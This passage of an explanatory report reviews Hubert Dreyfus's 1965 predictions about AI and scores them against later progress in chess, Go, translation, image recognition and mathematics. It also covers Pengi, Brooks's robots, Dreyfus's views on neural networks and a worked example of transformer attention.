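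He was firmer about non-formal tasks. He wrote that the project of using digital computers for them "seems to reach its absolute limit", because nobody can give the computer the information it is supposed to process. In his summary, he said that significant developments in both the non-formal and the complex-formal areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. His hedges therefore apply to how good a chess program might become, but not to translation or the need for non-digital machines.

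Papert complained that Dreyfus treated three separate claims as one: that a limit exists, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs could already do. He said that a limit at an unknown distance has no bearing on research. That is a fair objection, and Dreyfus's four areas partly meet it by identifying which tasks lie beyond the limit.

### Chess

The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 played its last official game in October 1960 and lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus told this story with relish and added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Later writers sometimes turned his account of this one game into a prediction. For example, according to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old.

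Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, then wrote a much better program, Mac Hack. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Mac Hack won easily. At the time, an article in which Dreyfus retold the story of the ten-year-old was in press. A computing newsletter printed the game, and its only comment was Dreyfus's line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him, because he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones would do.

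He was right about that sentence. But he had also listed chess among the tasks where significant progress would require a different kind of machine. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant progress. If it did, the forecast had failed almost at once. If playing creditable tournament chess was not significant, Dreyfus had no grounds for calling people deluded for hoping only for ordinary human competence. Dreyfus had never defined "significant". In 1972 he still rated the best programs as middling amateurs and thought Mac Hack had stopped improving, as he would expect of a digital computer.

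Chess programs kept improving. Newborn (2020) gives much of the credit, in *The Laughing is Over*, to the annual tournaments that the Association for Computing Machinery held for a quarter of a century from 1970. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which settled the matter on any definition of "significant".

Deep Blue won in a way Dreyfus had thought would not work. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built it, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it searched more than 100 million positions a second, far more than any person does. Dreyfus had expected a program with fixed definitions of terms such as "danger" to play crudely. Deep Blue used about 8,000 fixed definitions, but its deep search made up for their crudeness.

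Dreyfus also suggested in the paper that a chess player who could have a machine count out the moves would be formidable, and this held up for a time. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 2005 tournament open to mixed teams of humans and computers, which two amateurs with three computers won against grandmasters who also had machines. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

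### Simon's deadlines

Simon had given a computer until November 1967 to become champion, so Deep Blue was nearly thirty years late.

Simon's forecast of an important new theorem was mistakenly thought to have come true. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked it up and found the proof attributed to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Papert replied that Ashby had admired the proof for its simplicity and never called the theorem important. He added that the story had become exaggerated, since people first produced the proof in 1956 by working through Minsky's rules by hand, before anyone had written the program. On either account, the proof did not fulfill Simon's forecast.

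A better candidate arrived in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. McCune (1997) described the proof in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*. The theorem was new, though whether it was "important" is a matter of taste.

Simon's other two forecasts are harder to judge. He did not say which critics had to like the computer's music, and Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that psychologists had partly fulfilled the forecast about their theories. Optimists had meanwhile set new deadlines. As Brey recounts, Simon wrongly predicted in 1965 that by 1985 computers would do anything a person can do, and Minsky wrongly predicted in 1967 that AI would reach all its important goals within a generation.

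### Go, language, images and theorems

Computers took much longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn in Go, against 35 in chess, which is far too many for Deep Blue's approach. The program it describes, AlphaGo, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Against the European champion, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it chose them better. This is much closer than Deep Blue's search to what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and AlphaGo did it on digital computers.

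Dreyfus looked right about translation for decades. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. By 2014, however, computers could translate most passages to "at least an understandable level", according to Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

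Hassan and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft then claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) found in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that raters preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents instead of isolated sentences. So context was still machine translation's weak point, as Dreyfus would have expected.

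A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. This takes the same sort of knowledge about sizes as Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) reports that by 2019 language models had passed 90% accuracy on the standard set of schemas. Today's models translate long documents and handle most ambiguities of this kind easily.

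Image recognition followed a similar course. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and gets five guesses for each. The human error rate was 5.1%, though that figure came mainly from one trained volunteer. People kept their lead for longer on distorted patterns, which Dreyfus had specifically mentioned. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared people and networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered pictures. By then the best networks did better on most sets of pictures than people who saw each picture only briefly.

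Progress in mathematics came last, and quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, July 2026) notes that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. These results fulfil Simon's forecast of important new mathematics nearly sixty years late, and go far beyond the "small extent" that Dreyfus allowed.

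### The score at four dates

The table scores eight of the paper's claims as a fair-minded observer might have scored them in each year. The scores are original to this report. "Open" means nothing had clearly contradicted the claim, and "weakened" means there were partial counterexamples.

| Claim in the 1965 paper | 1975 | 1997 | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will miss Simon's ten-year deadlines (implied) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
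| Associationistic and simple-formal tasks can be programmed | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Chess: only to a small extent | Open | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Go: only to a small extent | Open | Open | Open | Wrong |
| Proofs in undecidable mathematics: only to a small extent | Open | Open | Open | Wrong |
| Translation in context: not on digital computers | Open | Open | Weakened | Wrong |
| Varied and distorted patterns: not on digital computers | Open | Weakened | Weakened | Wrong |
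| Significant progress on complex-formal and non-formal tasks needs non-digital machines | Open | Weakened | Weakened | Wrong |

Some of these entries are arguable. The pattern recognition forecast counts as weakened by 1997 because banks had begun using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. The mathematics forecast remains open despite the Robbins proof, because one success is compatible with "a small extent". In 2014 the best Go programs still needed a head start of several stones against professionals.

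In 1975 Dreyfus had an excellent record. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he had quoted the British mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field and found that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". But a forecast that something will not happen fails only when it happens, which may take a long time, so a good record after ten years was weak evidence for a permanent limit. By 2026 all six of his forecasts of little or no progress had failed. The two forecasts that survived were the easiest to get right. He had said that other people's deadlines were too short, and that computers could do the kinds of task they were already doing.

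The last column is harsh in that it treats a forecast that held for fifty years the same as one that failed immediately. Anyone deciding in 1965 whether to expect good machine translation within their career would have done better to listen to Dreyfus than to the optimists.

Dreyfus wrote that machines able to do non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", but AlphaGo and today's language models run on digital computers. A sympathetic reader might also take "digital computers" to mean programs made of hand-written rules. Many of the forecasts in the lower half of the table would then hold up, but Dreyfus's wording rules out that reading.

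### The 2014 assessment

Armstrong and colleagues used Dreyfus's paper as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions. They classed it under "issues and metastatements", which covers claims about problems with an approach to AI or about the field as a whole. Their other categories were dated forecasts, conditional scenarios and plans. They thought Dreyfus had relied on philosophical argument, his own non-expert judgement and the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases. His outside view was that every branch of AI went through the same cycle of early success, excitement, difficulty and stalling.

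They called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and said he was often right for the right reasons, above all about ambiguity, context and the unconscious side of recognising things. They faulted him mainly for pushing his predictions to extremes, citing machines that by 2014 could win at chess, translate passably and beat people at the quiz show Jeopardy!. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. They reasonably set this aside because the 1965 text strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

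Some of the details are less reliable. They credited Dreyfus with foreseeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, although Mac Hack beat him about two years later. They also quoted "the boundary may be near" as an example of his extremism, but that phrase is a hedge, and "the boundary is near" would have been a better example.

Armstrong and colleagues argued that in 1965 a sensible person had good reasons to dismiss a philosopher who contradicted the experts, but would have been wrong to do so. Most outsiders who make such predictions are wrong, however, so believing them all would be no better. They concluded that the computer scientists should at least have admitted that Dreyfus might be right, and watched whether the cycle of excitement and stalling continued. This is sensible advice, but one case cannot show how often outsiders are worth listening to. Their collection of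 95 predicted dates for human-level AI is better evidence, because the experts' guesses were about as scattered as everyone else's. It is less relevant to Dreyfus himself, because he gave no dates.

The assessment is also a limited measure of Dreyfus's record. It covers only the 1965 paper, so it doesn't evaluate the four assumptions he set out in 1972. It also doesn't score his claims one by one, although the same study did this for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The researchers split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true, while reviews Kurzweil had commissioned put the figure above 85%. The assessment of Dreyfus rests on the general impressions of three readers, and the gap between Kurzweil's two scores suggests that such impressions can be unreliable.

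The choice of cases matters too. People remember Dreyfus partly because the field ran into trouble, and critics whose doubts proved groundless are less likely to appear in a study of famous predictions. Armstrong and colleagues warned against hindsight bias in their discussion of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, and they tried to judge Dreyfus as a reader of 1965 would have. But a forecast can be called "prescient" only in hindsight, and that judgment depends on when one looks back.

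The retrospective dates from May 2014, almost two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and twelve years before an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. At the time, programs could not use the context of a whole document.

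## Systems built on his ideas, and the challenge of neural networks

Some researchers treated Dreyfus's criticism as design advice. In March 1986, graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory invited him to give a talk called "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*", a reference to Heidegger's main work. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) traced one kind of "Heideggerian AI" to the discussion that followed. The label covers systems that engage directly with their surroundings, without an internal symbolic model of the world. Terry Winograd, who had written a famous symbolic program at MIT before losing faith in the approach, found it ironic that this work began in a laboratory so hostile to Dreyfus.

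### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two of the MIT students, presented a program called Pengi in 1987. It played a video game in which a penguin runs through a maze of ice blocks while bees hunt it. Either side can kill the other by kicking a block into it.

Pengi went straight from what was on the screen to an action. A conventional planning program would have stored the position of every block and bee, searched for a series of moves that led to a goal, and then carried them out. In a fast game, the stored positions would soon be out of date. Pengi also identified things by their current role for the player, such as "the bee chasing me", rather than by permanent names for individual bees. If another bee took over the chase, Pengi responded to it in the same way.

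Agre and Chapman called these deictic representations, borrowing the linguists' term for words such as "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who is speaking. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) quoted Chapman's example, "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from", which refers to different cups on different occasions.

In a 1997 book that Dreyfus quotes, Agre acknowledged that the proposal rested on "a rough analogy with Heidegger's analysis of everyday intentionality". Pengi's roles correspond to Heidegger's hammer in use, as opposed to a hammer that someone stops to examine as an object with properties.

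Dreyfus's own part was smaller than this suggests. Agre had already spent a couple of years filling notebooks with detailed accounts of routines such as washing the dishes, and had come to doubt that people plan their way through them. To find words for this doubt, he sought out people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, including Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They got him reading *Being and Time*, which he found impenetrable at first because he kept trying to read it as the specification of a machine.

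Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, held that Dreyfus had contributed nothing to the field's progress. Pengi is a small counterexample. The neural networks behind today's systems had other origins, and Dreyfus himself wrote that they were inspired by neuroscience rather than philosophy.

Dreyfus thought Agre had understood one point in Heidegger better than he himself had. Dreyfus had taken the "ready-to-hand" to be a class of objects, equipment, while Agre saw that it concerned what a thing is for. But Dreyfus objected that in Pengi "no skill is involved and no learning takes place". When a block with the right role came close enough, a rule made the penguin kick it. The programmers had decided in advance what could matter, so Pengi avoided the relevance problem without solving it.

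Agre later had doubts of his own about Pengi. It viewed the whole maze from above and had no real location in it, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. It could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen.

### Robots without a map

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, applied a similar idea to robots. A robot that keeps an internal map has to work out which entries to change whenever something moves, which is one form of the frame problem. In 1986 Brooks described a mobile robot that kept checking its sensors and had no map to update. He denied that Heidegger had influenced him, though he later said Dreyfus was right that the way people act depends closely on having a body.

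Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do. For people, what matters in their surroundings changes with the situation. A teacher, for example, ignores the classroom windows until the room gets too warm, then sees them as something to open. Brooks's robots could not learn to respond to such changes, and Brooks had left learning for future research.

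Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would speak, coordinate its hands and eyes, and protect itself. By 2007 Cog was in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the team had been making slow progress on every goal, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students would not have left if the project had been making progress. That argument is weak, since students leave for many reasons. His better argument was that nobody had shown that insect-like reactions lead towards human intelligence. His brother Stuart had compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

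Dreyfus preferred the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied the sense of smell in rabbits. In Freeman's model, experience gives the rabbit's brain a set of stable patterns of activity, and each sniff moves the brain into one of them. The whole set collapses and re-forms with the next sniff. The smell of a carrot, for example, gets its significance from the rabbit's history, so the brain does not have to look up a stored fact about carrots.

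Freeman ran his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus did not object. But Dreyfus thought that things would matter to such a system as they do to people only if it also included a detailed model of a human body, with human needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He wrote that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

### What Dreyfus made of neural networks

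By then Dreyfus had been writing about neural networks for almost twenty years. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) described them as the old rival of symbolic AI. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Minsky and Papert showed in a 1969 book that the simplest perceptrons would have to be impractically large to do certain tasks, such as telling whether all the dots in a pattern are connected. Their proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but researchers largely abandoned the approach until the 1980s.

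The Dreyfus brothers liked that nobody has to give a neural network rules, only examples of inputs with the right outputs. They thought this might show that Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein were right that people can act intelligently in the world without having a theory of it.

In 1992 Dreyfus cited evidence from NETtalk, a network that had learned to read English aloud from several pages of text and their pronunciation. When researchers trained it from different random starting points, they found no consistent set of features inside it, which suggested that it had not discovered a theory of pronunciation. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small network. Researchers have since found that separately trained image networks often develop some of the same features, such as edge detectors.

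The brothers mainly doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples is compatible with many rules, and a network may learn one that no person would. Dreyfus described an army network trained to distinguish photographs of forests with tanks from photographs without them. It succeeded on the original pictures but failed on new ones. The tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source and the story may be a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.

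Designers could prevent such mistakes by restricting what a network could learn, but then the good judgement would come from the designers rather than the network. The brothers suggested that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions and a humanlike body that could get hurt. They concluded that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

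By 1992 Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of from a teacher's answers. A backgammon program had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. Dreyfus called the method a small step in the right direction, but thought substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. One reason was that he believed the brain had far more connections than any foreseeable computer could match. Another was that a programmer has to write the rule for rewards, whereas people sense directly, through their needs and emotions, how they are doing.

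Dreyfus also saw a problem he called the circularity of relevance. A baseball manager sends in a substitute batter, who wins the game. The owner complains that, according to the computer, the substitute has the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute has the higher average in day games, and the owner counters that he does worse against left-handed pitchers. Knowing which statistic matters requires knowing what kind of situation this is, which in turn requires recalling the relevant past situations. Dreyfus thought that only experience gets a manager out of this circle, and that nobody knew how to give a machine the same ability.

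In *Dreyfus on AI*, Sharkey (2023) complains that Dreyfus became too receptive to neural networks, which in Sharkey's view reduce intelligence to electrical events. Dreyfus welcomed them as an alternative to symbolic AI, but he expected them to fall far short of human intelligence.

### How "river" changes "bank"

Current language models can be used to test Dreyfus's 1965 claim that interpreting words is circular, because a computer would have to fix every word's meaning before it could fix any. These models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is called attention:

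Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It multiplies each vector by three grids of numbers learned in training, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The symbols mean the following:

- Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row for each word.
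- Kᵀ is K turned on its side. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other.
- d is the length of each query and key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long.
- Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the row's total.
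- Multiplying by V gives each word a new vector, which is the weighted average of all the values.

Suppose the input is "river bank" and each vector has only two numbers, the first for water and the second for money. "River" is (2, 0), and the ambiguous "bank" is (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let each word's query, key and value all equal its vector. Since d is 2, we divide the scores by about 1.41.

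| Word | Scores with "river" and "bank" | After dividing by √2 | Weights | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 and 2 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 0.80 and 0.20 | (1.80, 0.20) |
| bank | 2 and 2 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 0.50 and 0.50 | (1.50, 0.50) |

"Bank" has moved towards water. If the first word were "savings", with the vector (0, 2), the same calculation would move "bank" to (0.50, 1.50), towards money.

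Both new vectors depend only on the old ones, so the computer can calculate them at the same time, and neither word's meaning has to be settled before the other's. A transformer repeats the operation in many layers. Another round would move "bank" to (1.67, 0.33), which is closer to water but still a mix of the two meanings.

Real models use much longer vectors, whose numbers rarely have such neat meanings, and they perform other operations between the rounds of attention. Models that write text usually let each word draw only on itself and the words before it. "River" would then stay at (2, 0), while "bank" would change as in the table. A clue later in a sentence can't change the vector of an earlier word, but it can affect everything the model computes after that point.

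This answers the circularity argument. Dreyfus was right that a digital computer needs definite inputs, but a definite list of numbers can stand for an indefinite meaning. This answer also improves on Papert's reply about simultaneous equations, because training finds the right equations instead of requiring somebody to write them down.

Attention also helps with relevance, a harder problem than ambiguity, because the weights determine how much each word affects the others. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, writes that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, since they can pick out what matters without endless rules for recognising contexts. This seems right for words already in the text, which the network handles partly by brute force, scoring every permitted pair. But the network also has to draw on facts that the text leaves out. If a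 racing report mentions goldenrod by the track, any connection with a horse's allergies has to come from what the network learned in training.

### Was he right after all?

One can read deep learning as vindicating Dreyfus. Hand-written rules gave way to skills learned from examples, and systems with those skills handle the odd uses of words that he said would defeat any set of rules. He had also argued since 1972 that people do not need a theory of a domain to act well in it, and neural networks show that a machine can manage without anyone writing one down.

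But this supports his case against symbolic AI, not his 1965 claim that progress would require non-digital machines. In 1992 he wrote that a computer simulating a network does not count as a symbol-manipulating system, which was reasonable but narrowed his original claim. He also doubted that networks would generalise well without humanlike brains, bodies and needs, so someone who followed his advice in 1992 would have expected little from neural networks, the approach that later worked.

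The opposite reading is that deep learning refutes Dreyfus, because machines without bodies now do much of what he said they could not. A television debate in the early 1990s raised the same issue. Dreyfus's opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world. Language models have none of these, yet they learned a great deal of common sense from text. This is strong evidence that a learner can get this far without a body of its own, but it does not show that bodies are irrelevant, because people with bodies wrote the text.

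Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, think that text may also have let the models get by on familiar material. Without mentioning Dreyfus, they argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that past data do not represent. They also distrust high test scores. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove machines incapable, but they predict that machines will fail on new material that developers have kept out of training.

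AI's mathematical results of 2026 count against that prediction. The problems were unsolved, so the training data cannot have contained their solutions. But these results do not settle the matter, because mathematics has fixed rules and Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with open-ended situations such as conversation.

Mathematics also doesn't test bodily skill, which was central to what Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty. Robotics does, and its progress has been slower. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training, though they still made mistakes. This goes well beyond what Brooks's robots did, which was to respond to fixed features of their surroundings. The π0.5 robots have no hunger, fear or upbringing, so at least some everyday skills do not require a body much like a human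 one.

A third reading is that Dreyfus's deeper point still holds despite all these successes. Shakeri argues that a transformer calculates relevance but does not care about anything, because it cannot die and so has nothing at stake. Shakeri thinks this is why AI systems cannot ask whether they are pursuing the right goal, and gives the example of a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. The example is not very convincing, because a program built only to cut costs would do this whether or not it cared about anything. Language models can at least raise objections to a goal, although that does not show that they care about it. Shakeri also says that the argument is not meant to replace technical explanations of such failures, which makes it hard to test.

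Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make claims that are easier to check. They cite Dreyfus as a critic of both symbolic AI and neural networks, and argue that the relations between words in a transformer are "flat" because words refer only to other words, not to a world. They say a model might therefore explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived about nineteen centuries later. They admit that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to safeguards that hide the problem.

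The paper also argues that a transformer cannot decline to answer, since it always has to produce another word. But a model can produce the words "I don't know" and can learn when to do so. In another example, a television will not turn on after someone spills coffee on the remote control. The paper claims that models often fail to connect the two events, but current models do so easily. Its specific examples have not held up well, but models do still invent facts, and the paper may be right that this problem will never go away entirely.

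Dreyfus himself could not have been satisfied with the third reading, that machines find what is relevant but do not care about it. He said that people find what is relevant because things matter to them, and that a machine without human needs would therefore get it wrong. That may still be a good description of people, but today's models show that there are other ways to find what is relevant.
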